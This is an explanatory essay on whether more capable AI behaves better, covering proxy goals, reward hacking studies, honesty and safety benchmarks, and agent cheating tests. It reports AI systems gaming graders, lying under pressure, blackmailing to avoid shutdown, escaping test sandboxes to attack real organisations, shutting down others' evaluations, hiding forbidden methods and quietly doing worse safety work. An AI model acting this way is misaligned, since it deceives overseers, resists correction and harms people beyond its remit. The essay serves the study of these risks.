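Hibbard replied the next day that an AI which merely reacted to an immediate signal would not be intelligent, and that an intelligent mind would develop a model of the world that connected happiness with family, freedom, friends and meaningful work. A baby first loves its mother for warmth and milk, and as its mind develops, those simple values become part of a much richer attachment. Hibbard said that he was moved by the sound of happiness in his wife's voice, but had never thought of replacing her with a doll and a tape recorder. His example describes a person who loves his wife, but someone who valued only the sound could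 have just as detailed a model of her, and would use it to decide whether she or the tape recorder would produce the sound more reliably.

The argument resumed in 2006, when Yudkowsky asked in a chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks* whether Hibbard's AI would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. Hibbard found this contradictory, because the AI would have to be intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley face from a human face. Yudkowsky answered that "the AI *is* the code", so it can't stand apart from its instructions, inspect them and refuse the bad ones.

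He also distinguished between telling two things apart and classifying them as people want. Any computer can tell a smiley face from a photograph of a smile, because the pixels are different, but whether an AI counts both as smiles depends on which category it has learned. *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky's later essay on the dispute, illustrates this with a story about the US Army, which may be a legend. Researchers trained a neural network to find camouflaged tanks, and it passed their tests perfectly but failed the Pentagon's. All their photographs of tanks had been taken on cloudy days, and the network had learned to recognise clouds.

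A bigger network could have made the same mistake, because the photographs fitted both categories equally well, along with a great many others. A black-and-white picture 256 pixels wide and 256 high has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2<sup>65,536</sup> possible pictures. The number of ways to sort those pictures into smiles and non-smiles is 2 raised to the power of that number. Examples rule out some of these ways, but an enormous number remain, and the AI's learning method determines which one it adopts.

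Hibbard accepted that "classify" was the better word, but argued that people agree about most classifications and that an AI could learn the consensus. He had already revised his proposal in 2004 so that the AI would keep learning what humans and happiness are, and would be reinforced when the people it recognised agreed with its judgements. Yudkowsky thought the same problem would arise with agreement, since the AI might mass-produce something it classified as people saying yes.

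Hibbard was right about what a very capable AI could know. Even current language models can explain why a drawing of a smile isn't a happy person. But he wrote that an AI would learn the consensus "if its reinforcement value for learning classifications is to agree with humans", and that condition is hard to meet. During training, an AI gets the same reinforcement for agreeing with people as for obtaining signs of their agreement. The two differ only once the AI can produce those signs without agreeing with people.

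### Understanding without caring

Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, took Hibbard's side. He imagines an AI that tries to maximise human happiness by putting everyone on an intravenous drip. Its programmers tell it that its reasoning can go wrong, that a design error has made it act against their intentions, and that they are therefore cancelling the drip. In his story, this ends badly only if the AI replies that it doesn't care.

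Loosemore thinks that a superintelligence couldn't coherently say this. It would know that its concepts were vague, that its probabilities could be wrong, and that it had to cut its searches short for lack of time. An AI that knew this but still treated its conclusions as final would contradict itself. Loosemore expects it to notice the contradiction and change its own design. It would give up rigid logic for something more like a human mind, which balances many weak constraints at once. It would also protect the code that checked its plans against its makers' intentions. A later version of the essay, *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, makes the weaker claim that the AI would probably make itself "less unstable, and (probably) safer".

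Loosemore makes a good case against an AI that never doubts its beliefs. But the programmers in his story object to the AI's goal, and an AI can doubt all its beliefs without doubting its goal. It could believe, without contradiction, both that its makers wanted something else and that the drip would produce the most dopamine. These beliefs conflict only if it aims to do what its makers wanted.

In reply to an earlier statement of Loosemore's argument, Rob Bensinger argued that a superintelligence could understand its makers' wishes better than they did and still not care about them. That understanding would be part of its beliefs about the world, and none of those beliefs would change its goal. As Dung also argued, it would have reason to protect the goal it had.

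Bensinger pointed out that if programmers want an AI to adopt their real intentions once it is intelligent enough to understand them, they have to write that instruction into the seed AI, before there is a superintelligence to interpret it. If they could write it correctly, they would already have solved the problem of giving an AI the goals they intend.

Language models now learn from text what people mean by words such as "happy" and "consent" before developers train them to behave in particular ways. Developers can therefore write instructions in ordinary English and expect the model to understand them. This removes part of Bensinger's difficulty, but the later training still rewards whatever behaviour scores highly. Whether the model's goal becomes doing what its instructions mean or getting a high score depends on how closely the scoring matches that meaning.

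Another of Loosemore's puzzles has a similar answer. Yudkowsky had suggested including code that makes the AI check its plans with the programmers, but warned that the AI might rewire their brains to make them approve. Loosemore asks why it would rewire them before asking. It would do so if its goal was to get their approval. An AI that wanted to know whether its plan was good would ask first, because approval from rewired programmers would not be evidence that the plan was good.

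### How a partial goal goes wrong

A proxy goal matches only part of what an AI's designers want. Suppose people care about two things, *a* and *b*, and the value they get from them is √*a* + √*b*, so each extra unit of either is worth less than the last. The programmers include only *a* in the AI's goal, so the AI tries to make *a* as large as possible.

| | *a* (all the AI cares about) | *b* | Value to people |
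|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| The AI produces more *a* at no cost | 7 | 5 | 4.88 |
| The AI also turns all of *b* into *a* | 12 | 0 | 3.46 |

If the AI can take only the first step, its goal looks good. If it can also turn *b* into *a*, people start to lose at once, and by the time it has converted about 3.5 of the 5 units, they are worse off than at the start. The AI makes no factual errors, and its own score never falls.

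Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a general result of this kind. In their model, people care about several features of the world, but the AI's goal includes only some of them. Because resources are limited, the AI can't keep increasing those features without reducing others. In one example, the designers of a website that recommends content care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but they tell the system to maximise only the first two. Total value rises at first, then falls below its starting level. This happens whichever two features the designers choose.

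In this example, resources are limited so that the squares of the four quantities can't add up to more than 100. The best total is therefore 20, with 5 of each. A system that puts everything into revenue and engagement gets about 7.1 of each, for a total of 14.1.

Under certain conditions, the loss has no limit, whatever method the AI uses to pursue its goal. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction must be either impossible or bad for people, and at least one feature left out of the goal must be able to get extremely bad. The second condition fails in the example with *a* and *b*, where the value can't drop below 3.46 because *b* can't go below zero.

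Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that people can avoid the loss by repeatedly changing the goal to the features they currently care about most. In the example, people would tell the AI to switch to *b* once *a* reached 7. This works only if the AI wastes no resources, doesn't interfere with people's ability to change the goal, and doesn't change the world too fast for them to react. The last condition is harder to meet as an AI becomes more capable.

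### Early experiments with flawed rewards

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) tested nine flawed rewards in four simulated settings, varying the agents' capability through network size, length of training and other factors. With five of the nine rewards, more capable agents did worse by the measure the designers cared about, and in four cases the drop was sudden. In one setting, the agent controlled some of the cars where a side road joined a motorway. The designers wanted short journeys but rewarded high average speed. Small networks learned to merge smoothly, but larger ones learned to stop on the side road so that the cars on the motorway could go fast, while those behind the stopped car waited. With the other four rewards, more capable agents did not do worse.

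In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied the method developers use to train chatbots. People compare pairs of answers, a program called a reward model learns to predict their choices, and developers train the chatbot to score well with the reward model. To avoid the expense of collecting human judgements, Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of the people and trained smaller ones to imitate it. They could then compare the score a chatbot was trained to raise, which came from a smaller model, with the "true" score from the large one.

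In the simplest version the chatbot writes *n* answers and the small reward model picks its favourite. Let *d* measure how far this moves the chatbot's answers from what it would originally have written. The true score changes by

$$R(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),$$

where *α* and *β* depend on the reward model. It rises until *d* reaches *α*/2*β* and then falls, so going twice as far as the best point wipes out the whole gain. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using values of *n* up to 1,000, and it held up when they tested it with values up to 60,000.

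A chatbot with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) exploited the reward model no more than one with 1.2 billion. The larger chatbot had less to gain, but its true score peaked at almost the same point. With a bigger reward model, the true score rose higher. These results support the reliability claim more than the traffic experiment does, but Gao and colleagues tried only two sizes of chatbot. They also warned that neither was powerful enough to manipulate its reward model deliberately, and that their formulas might not hold for models that were.

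### Stronger models and flawed rewards since 2025

Later work has complicated both findings. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight reward models with between 0.6 and 20 billion parameters on pairs of answers, one good and one designed to fool them. Each model, on average, scored the good answer higher 68 to 84 per cent of the time, and the largest was fooled more often than several much smaller ones in most categories.

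Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much improvement a given amount of human feedback can support. With *M* comparisons, and with *K* measuring how far training may move the model from its starting point, the gain is roughly proportional to

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\,K\}}.$$

Once *K* exceeds log *M*, optimising harder doesn't help and may do harm. More feedback raises the limit very slowly; going from a thousand comparisons to a trillion would only double it. The formula fitted their experiments well, and they proved that no way of using the comparisons can beat the limit in their mathematical model. This supports Yudkowsky's remark to Hibbard that "You cannot throw computing power at this problem." But the proof assumes that the comparisons are the AI's only information about what people want, while a language model has already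 learned a great deal about that from text.

The evidence on whether stronger models exploit flawed rewards more often is mixed. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave AI coding agents 30 large programming tasks and a set of tests they could see. Hidden tests then checked whether the features worked together, as the instructions required. Every leading agent passed nearly all the visible tests, but even the strongest did worse on the hidden ones. The gap was smaller for stronger models. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up the answers to the visible tests.

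The gap also grew with the size of the task, by about 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the amount of code. Giving the agents more attempts to improve their programs didn't reliably close it. Zhao and colleagues treat the whole gap as exploitation, but an honest programmer who couldn't get the parts to work together would also pass the visible tests and fail the hidden ones. Stronger models may do better partly because they are better programmers.

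*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also found less exploitation in larger models, although the largest, with 32 billion parameters, exploited the reward 11.9 per cent of the time under the best conditions tested. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found the reverse among smaller models trained on coding tasks with a flawed grader. A model with 1.5 billion parameters exploited the flaw 8 per cent of the time, while three models with 7 or 8 billion did so between 45 and 50 per cent of the time. The larger models had also learned much more about what the grader would accept. *EvilGenie* (2025) found no significant overall trend over time. Exploitation fell among successive Anthropic reasoning models, but OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5 had higher rates on ambiguous problems, of which there were only nine.

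These results could all be true if capability has two opposite effects. A stronger model can more often do the task properly, so it has less to gain from cheating, but it is also better at finding ways to cheat. The 1.5-billion model may have been too weak to find the flaw, and the best coding agents may have been strong enough not to need one. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) offers some support for the second effect. It had five models play the word game Wordle with the solution stored somewhere in the computer's files. The harder the file was to find, the less often the models read it. Two of them always read it when it was in plain sight and never when they would have had to search. Better models may therefore exploit flaws that today's models don't find.

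If that explanation is right, the models that exploit less do so because honest work gets them better results, and they would cheat again on tasks too hard for them to do honestly. Correcting the underlying goal seems harder. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews a 2024 experiment that trained language models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to game. Some went on to rewrite their own reward, though in fewer than 1 per cent of cases. Neither training them to stop gaming the earlier tasks nor training them to be harmless fully eliminated this behaviour. The review describes such conditions as artificial and identifies the main uncertainty as whether models would do these things in more natural ones.

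### An AI that wants to get its goal right

Suppose the programmers in the example with *a* and *b* give the AI a different goal, to provide whatever people value, and mention *a* only as their best guess at what that is. An AI that isn't very capable still raises *a* from 5 to 7. A more capable AI asks people what they want or watches what they choose, and learns that *b* matters too. If it can also turn *a* back into *b*, it converts one unit. People then have 6 of each and get a value of 4.90, the most that 12 units can provide.

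The original AI, with the same abilities and the same mistaken guess, would have reduced the value to 3.46. The reliability claim therefore holds for an AI whose goal includes getting its goal right, but not for one that takes the programmers' guess as final. Even an AI that tries to get its goal right needs enough evidence about what people value before it does anything it can't undo.

A capable AI also needs the right idea of what it is looking for. If it took "whatever people value" to mean "whatever people say they are satisfied with", it could succeed by changing what people say, and it would treat their complaints as something to change too. Yudkowsky expected an AI to recover from its programmers' mistakes "because it is one's friend", but it could do so only if they had made no serious mistake in making it a friend.

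## Whether more capable AI models behave better

The orthogonality thesis leaves open whether capable AIs usually behave well in practice. Researchers can now look for evidence by giving the same behavioural tests to language models of very different capabilities. If the more capable models lied and cheated less, that would support the disposition claim, but it wouldn't settle the matter, because the tests measure a model's behaviour rather than its aims.

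Such a correlation is also hard to interpret because AI developers tend to give their newer models more safety training as well as more capability. Similarly, today's cars are faster than those of 1960 and fewer passengers die per mile, but this doesn't show that speed protects passengers, because manufacturers added seat belts and airbags over the same period.

Stronger models may also be better at recognising tests. According to the publication Transformer, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra mentioned in its written reasoning that it might be in a test much more often than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator with early access to Astra, concluded that this made its own tests less useful. Suppose two models both cheat on 10 per cent of real jobs and of tests they don't recognise, but never on tests they do recognise. If the older model recognises one test in five, testers will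 see it cheat 8 per cent of the time. If the newer one recognises four in five, they will see it cheat 2 per cent of the time.

The difficulty of the task also affects whether a model cheats. A model that can't write code can't tamper with the program that marks its code, and the studies of flawed rewards suggested that a model that can easily do a job honestly has little to gain from cheating. Testers therefore tend to give stronger models harder tasks, so the results aren't directly comparable with those of weaker models.

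### Which safety tests rise with capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, wanted to know whether people were presenting ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety. They collected the results of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning, which included school mathematics and medical questions. They rescaled each test so that its scores had a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. They then used principal component analysis, a standard technique that finds the weighted sum of the test scores on which the models differ most. If $b_{ij}$ is the rescaled score of model *i* on test *j*, and $w_j$ is the weight of that test, the model's capability score is

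$$C_i=\sum_j w_j\,b_{ij}.$$

This single number accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the results. Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability and by their scores on each safety test, and measured how closely the two rankings agreed. Spearman's correlation, the measure they used, is 1 if the rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. With *n* models and no ties, it is

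$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between a model's two ranks. For example, if the models that rank 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 for capability rank 2, 1, 3, 5 and 4 for safety, the correlation is 0.8.

| Safety test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
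| MT-Bench | Gives the kind of answers people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Shows less preference for stereotypes | 0.29 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Doesn't fill gaps in a story with stereotypes | −0.37 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Does less harm in text adventure games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the answer the user prefers | −0.67 |

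For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of about 0.68 with each other, so ETHICS, TruthfulQA and MT-Bench were at least as closely tied to capability as a typical capability test. ETHICS measures whether a model can identify what is wrong, which the hostile doctor could also do. MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test measure what models do when they have a reason to behave badly, and the stronger models did worse on both.

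Ren and colleagues suggest this distinction between moral knowledge and behavioural tendencies, but warn against relying on it without measuring each test. They class the correlations for MACHIAVELLI and sycophancy as low because they were looking for tests that capability alone would improve. But those correlations are negative, which matters for the disposition claim. The MACHIAVELLI evidence is weaker than the sycophancy evidence because MACHIAVELLI scores differed little between models, and a rank correlation ignores the size of the differences.

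Safety training doesn't explain the result for sycophancy very well. Ren and colleagues found almost the same correlation, −0.66, among base models, which have been trained to predict text but not yet to act as chatbots. One possible reason is that models that are better at predicting text are also better at guessing from a question which answer the user would like.

The choice of measure can also decide the result. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 70 per cent of the answers it gives with 70 per cent confidence are right. When Ren and colleagues measured only the gap between confidence and accuracy, chat models' calibration had a correlation of 0.20 with their accuracy. With the Brier score, another common measure, the correlation was 0.96, because that score also improves when a model gets more answers right. A developer comparing models by Brier score could therefore report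 that a new model was better at judging its own limits when it had only learned more facts.

### Knowing the truth and telling it

TruthfulQA has a similar problem, because a model with more knowledge will make fewer false statements by mistake. Several of the same researchers designed a test that separates a model's statements from its beliefs. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) has 1,500 examples, each built around a checkable claim, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5 per cent.

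Ren and colleagues first give the model a task in which it has a reason to misstate a fact, such as writing a press statement. They then ask about the fact neutrally three times. For yes-or-no claims, they also ask two indirect questions. Another language model judges which version of the claim each reply supports. If the neutral answers agree, they count as the tested model's belief. The model has lied if its statement under pressure contradicts that belief, and it is inaccurate if the belief contradicts the facts. When the researchers labelled 150 examples by hand, their verdicts matched the automatic ones 86 per cent of the time.

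Across 27 models, training computation had a correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty, measured as the share of examples in which a model did not lie. Grok 2 lied in 63 per cent of the examples, GPT-4o in 44.5 per cent and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6 per cent.

The scoring may explain part of the fall in honesty. A model can't lie about a claim if it has no consistent belief about it, and MASK counts such cases as not lying. Suppose two models each lie about half of the things they have beliefs about. If one has beliefs about 60 per cent of the examples and the other about 90 per cent, the first will lie in 30 per cent of the examples and the second in 45 per cent. The second will look less honest only because it knows more. But even if this explained the whole fall, the results would give no reason to think that models become more honest as they learn more.

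Developers' choices seem to have mattered more than capability. Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3 were both among the strongest openly available models of their time, but Llama lied in 28 per cent of the examples and DeepSeek in 53.5 per cent. Ren and colleagues also think the more honest models probably scored better because of design decisions and later training.

### Consistent and erratic failures

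A capable model that behaves badly might be pursuing a wrong goal, or it might just be unreliable. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to tell these apart by giving models the same question many times. They split a model's error into two parts:

$$\text{error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}.$$

Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 14 has a bias of 4 and no variance, so its squared error is 16. A model that answers 6 half the time and 14 the other half is right on average, so it has no bias, but its variance is 16, which gives it the same total error. Hägele and colleagues call the share of the error that comes from variance its incoherence, which is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second. The first model is like an agent steadily pursuing a wrong goal, and the second is like a surgeon with a shaky hand.

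Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of models, usually with at least 30 attempts at each question. The tasks included science questions, software repairs and questions about how an AI should behave. Failures were more erratic on questions that took the models longer to reason about. Harder questions usually take longer, so they also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were still more erratic, although they were right about as often.

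Model size had a less uniform effect. As Qwen3 models got larger, their errors became more consistent on easy questions and, if anything, more erratic on the hardest ones, though that trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. As these models got larger, their bias (systematic error) fell faster than their variance (inconsistent error).

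A model can become more incoherent while becoming less biased and less erratic. If its squared bias falls from 10 to 1 and its variance falls from 10 to 4, its incoherence rises from 50 to 80 per cent. Larger Qwen3 models got more answers right, and their scores improved fastest on the hardest questions. These results mostly support the reliability claim, even though the remaining errors on hard questions were increasingly random.

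Averaging several attempts at a question reduces the variance further, but an agent acting in the world often can't undo its first attempt. Hägele and colleagues expect advanced AIs to sometimes cause something like industrial accidents, and less often to pursue a wrong goal consistently. But they say the training objectives for their tasks were not meaningfully wrong. They worry that if developers reward the wrong thing, the resulting bias will come to dominate, because greater capability shrinks the other sources of error. The hospital AI that aims to lower blood pressure would then lower it very consistently.

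### Cheating by AI agents

Testers now also study agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves. In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, an analysis of tests that required models to find a hidden string of characters by breaking into simulated computer systems. The analysis counted an action as cheating if it went outside the task's scope or broke its rules to take a shortcut, such as looking up the solution online or attacking the wrong computer.

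Every model sometimes tried to cheat. According to the Chinese technology site 智东西, the rates were 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4, 11.4 per cent for GPT-5.5, 12.6 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, 9.1 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8 per cent for Claude Mythos Preview. OpenAI's three models made 475 attempts each, so the differences between them could easily be due to chance. AISI saw no clear trend with capability, and concluded that how developers train a model substantially affects whether it cheats. It also warned that its automatic monitor may have missed some cases.

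The differences were much larger in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026 to compare how often 20 models cheat at ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test, which has 25 scenarios and repeats each variant five times. One agent, asked to free up space in a shared file store, deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

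| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Anthropic's and OpenAI's best models were about equally capable in October 2026, when Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 and GPT-6 Astra 57 on an index of nine tests from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026). In Gray Swan's tests, a slightly later version of Astra cheated less often than Opus 5.5, but the difference may be small, because the plausible range for Opus 5.5's cheating rate is 1.2 to 7.8 per cent.

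Google's highest score on the index was 50, for Gemini 4 Argon, and Gray Swan found that Gemini 4 models cheated in 8.0 to 19.5 per cent of runs. Open-weight models, which anyone could download, scored 32 at most, and the four that Gray Swan tested cheated in 16.6 to 44.1 per cent of runs. Roughly speaking, the stronger groups of models cheated less.

However, these groups also come from different developers, and their training differs in ways outsiders can't see. The pattern also isn't the same for every kind of conduct. In Gray Swan's test of prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, Google's newest models were among the most resistant.

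A better comparison would change a model's capability without changing its training. Opus 5.5 scores 35 on the Artificial Analysis index at its lowest effort setting, where it reasons less before answering, and 58 at its highest. Testers could measure how often it cheats at each setting. But extra reasoning might also make it more likely to notice that it is being tested, so testers would need to check whether it had.

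### Successive models from the same developer

Comparing a developer's newer models with its earlier ones removes some of these differences. In 2025 Anthropic tested models in fictional dilemmas, including one in which an AI could avoid shutdown by blackmailing an engineer. Anthropic reports, in a summary quoted on skybrian-links' *Teaching Claude why*, that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96 per cent of cases and that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has done so in this test.

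Capability is unlikely to be the reason. Haiku is Anthropic's line of small models, and Opus 4 was the largest model of its generation. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) write in *Teaching Claude Why* that Opus 4 was more prone to this kind of misconduct than Sonnet 4, and that Anthropic had trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on invented dilemmas much like those in the test. After that training, Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone, but in situations unlike those it was trained on, it still misbehaved far more often than later models such as Opus 4.5.

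Later Claude models have not always behaved better than earlier ones. Anthropic rated Claude Mythos 5 slightly behind the earlier Mythos Preview on alignment, or how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend. But in Gray Swan's test, the cheating rate fell from 14.1 per cent for Opus 5 to 4.1 per cent for Opus 5.5.

For OpenAI's models, the answer depends heavily on the conduct tested. In July 2026 some of the company's agents escaped from an isolated test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time without the safeguards used in its products, and that GPT-6 Astra never did. This is a large improvement, but the incident gave OpenAI a strong reason to train its next model specifically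 to avoid this behaviour.

In November 2026, however, OpenAI reported that Astra did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol had shown essentially no such tendency. A test of whether a model stays within its authorised target could not have revealed this, because a model can do poor work while staying within that target. Poor work is also easy to mistake for an honest failure. OpenAI had judged Astra less likely overall than its predecessor to violate safety and security restrictions, and that judgement could still be correct.

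### The same model under different conditions

Experiments that change something other than capability give clearer evidence about causes. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) varied what 20,111 agents, running on six leading models, could see of their teammates' work. It defined reward hacking as cheating on a task to pass an automatic check. Among agents that had heard that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammates' work. Of those that saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94 per cent cheated.

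Rejecting a cheat did little to prevent cheating. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled as rejected, and 34 per cent still cheated after an AI reviewer had turned the cheat down. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were also more likely to cheat later on a new problem with an empty record (70 per cent, compared with 32 per cent of those that had seen nothing). In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest.

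Vaid found these differences among agents of similar capability, so what an agent sees others do can strongly affect its behavior. Testing an agent alone is therefore a limited way to predict how it will act among others. According to Faisal, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages in the incident that led to the attack on Hugging Face.

Kutasov and colleagues trained separate copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on different material and put each copy into fictional situations where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The original model misbehaved in 22 per cent of cases on average. Training on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting very similar temptations lowered the rate only to 15 per cent. When the examples also showed the assistant explaining its values and why it was refusing, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. Roughly tripling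 the amount of this material lowered it to about 1 per cent.

Kutasov and colleagues trained the model on examples of giving advice, in which a user, not the AI, faces a dilemma and could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight. The assistant gives a thoughtful answer in line with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how the model should behave and why. Three million tokens (words or parts of words) of this advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of examples that resembled the test. The model trained on advice also did best on a broader assessment of misbehaviour, so it seems to have learned more than how to pass one kind of test.

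In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a base model on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave admirably, rather than on examples of the assistant's conduct, and then gave it ordinary chat training. In one test, this reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent. They think that when safety training doesn't cover a situation, a model tends to fall back on what it learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about dangerous AIs. In support of this, they found that Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in one test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

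The situations were fictional and Anthropic was testing its own model, but these comparisons isolate the effect of training much better than comparisons between developers do, because the copies of Sonnet 4 started with the same abilities. Depending on what Kutasov and colleagues taught them, the copies misbehaved in more than a fifth of cases or hardly ever. This fits Yudkowsky's view in 2000 that friendliness would have to come from the programmers, though here the developers taught good conduct through examples instead of writing it into the code.

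Capability still helped, because Claude itself wrote the advice used in the training and then revised each answer to fit the constitution more closely. When Kutasov and colleagues left out the revision, the rate of misbehaviour was 19 per cent instead of about 1 per cent. A model that understood ethics less well could not have written such good training material. But a developer who wanted a ruthless AI could have the same model write material that teaches ruthlessness.

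## Why a better-behaved agent can be more dangerous

Gray Swan's cheating rates, like most behavioural scores, measure how often a model misbehaves. The harm that a model does also depends on how much work people give it and how bad each failure is. If an agent carries out *N* tasks a day, fails in a harmful way at a proportion *p* of them, and does harm *h* on average each time it fails, its expected harm per day is

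$$H=N\,p\,h.$$

Suppose a company replaces an AI agent with a more capable one. The figures are invented.

| | Older agent | Newer agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks a day | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Failure rate | 2% | 0.5% |
| Harm per failure | 1 | 3 |
| Expected harm a day | 20 | 150 |

The newer agent is better behaved than the older one. It fails a quarter as often, and its expected harm per task is 0.015 instead of 0.02. But it does ten times as many tasks, so it causes 7.5 times as much total harm. To bring the total back down to 20 with the same workload and harm per failure, it would have to fail only once in 1,500 tasks, one-thirtieth as often as the older agent.

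Expected harm rises because people give a more capable agent more work, and work in which mistakes do more harm. If the company gave the newer agent only the original 1,000 tasks, and each failure still did harm of 1, expected harm would fall from 20 to 5.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic wrote in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview that the model was the best-aligned it had released "by a significant margin", but also that it "likely poses the greatest alignment-related risk" of any it had released. Anthropic had decided not to release the model to the public, largely because it was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software, and had instead offered it to organisations that maintain important software.

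Anthropic explained this with the analogy of a seasoned mountain guide, who may put clients in more danger than a careless novice does. People hire the seasoned guide for harder climbs, and the guide can take them to the most dangerous and remote parts of those climbs, so the added difficulty can outweigh the guide's greater caution.

It then gave three reasons why a more capable model poses more risk. When such a model acts on a bad intention or a dangerous misunderstanding, it can do more damage. It often solves problems in ways that an average user wouldn't think of, so a casual observer is less likely to notice that something is wrong. And because it usually works well alone, people give it more freedom and watch it less closely.

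The first reason concerns the size of *h*. The other two concern oversight, which also affects *h* because a failure that someone stops in time does little harm. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published the same day, notes that a model does harm only if it attempts something harmful and the attempt succeeds. If people stop nine attempts in ten, then relax and stop only seven, the harm triples without any change in the model. Anthropic judged the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models".

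The company had seen a few dozen significant incidents while its own staff used the model, nearly all of them with earlier versions. When a researcher asked one version to end a particular evaluation, it also shut down every other user's similar evaluations, despite specific warnings to be careful. In a test, a simulated user asked another version to try to escape from a secured computer and send a message to the researcher. It did both, then posted details of its method on obscure but public websites without being asked.

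Such acts were rare. Anthropic detected attempts to get round restrictions in less than 0.01 per cent of the model's responses in internal use. But at that rate, a model producing a million responses a day could make nearly 100 attempts a day. Earlier versions also occasionally tried to hide what they had done. One obtained an answer by a forbidden method and wrote in its reasoning that its final answer shouldn't be too accurate. Anthropic found no clear case of such concealment in the final version.

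Before letting staff use the model as an agent, Anthropic spent 24 hours testing it for signs of misalignment. The tests missed the most worrying behaviour, which appeared only in later use. Part of the difficulty is that tests can easily miss rare behaviour. If a model does something once in 100,000 sessions, testers who run 10,000 sessions have about a 90 per cent chance of missing it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* concludes that control should depend mainly on releasing models in stages and monitoring them in use, with testing before release as a necessary supplement.

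"Best-aligned" also described the model's typical behaviour, and Anthropic reported exceptions. When outside testers gave the model a record in which it had already begun to sabotage its safeguards, it was more than twice as likely as earlier models to continue. So *p* had fallen on average but risen in at least one unusual situation.

### Attacks on real systems during tests

In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had entered the systems of three real organisations while trying to find a piece of hidden information in a fictional network. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left them connected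 to the internet.

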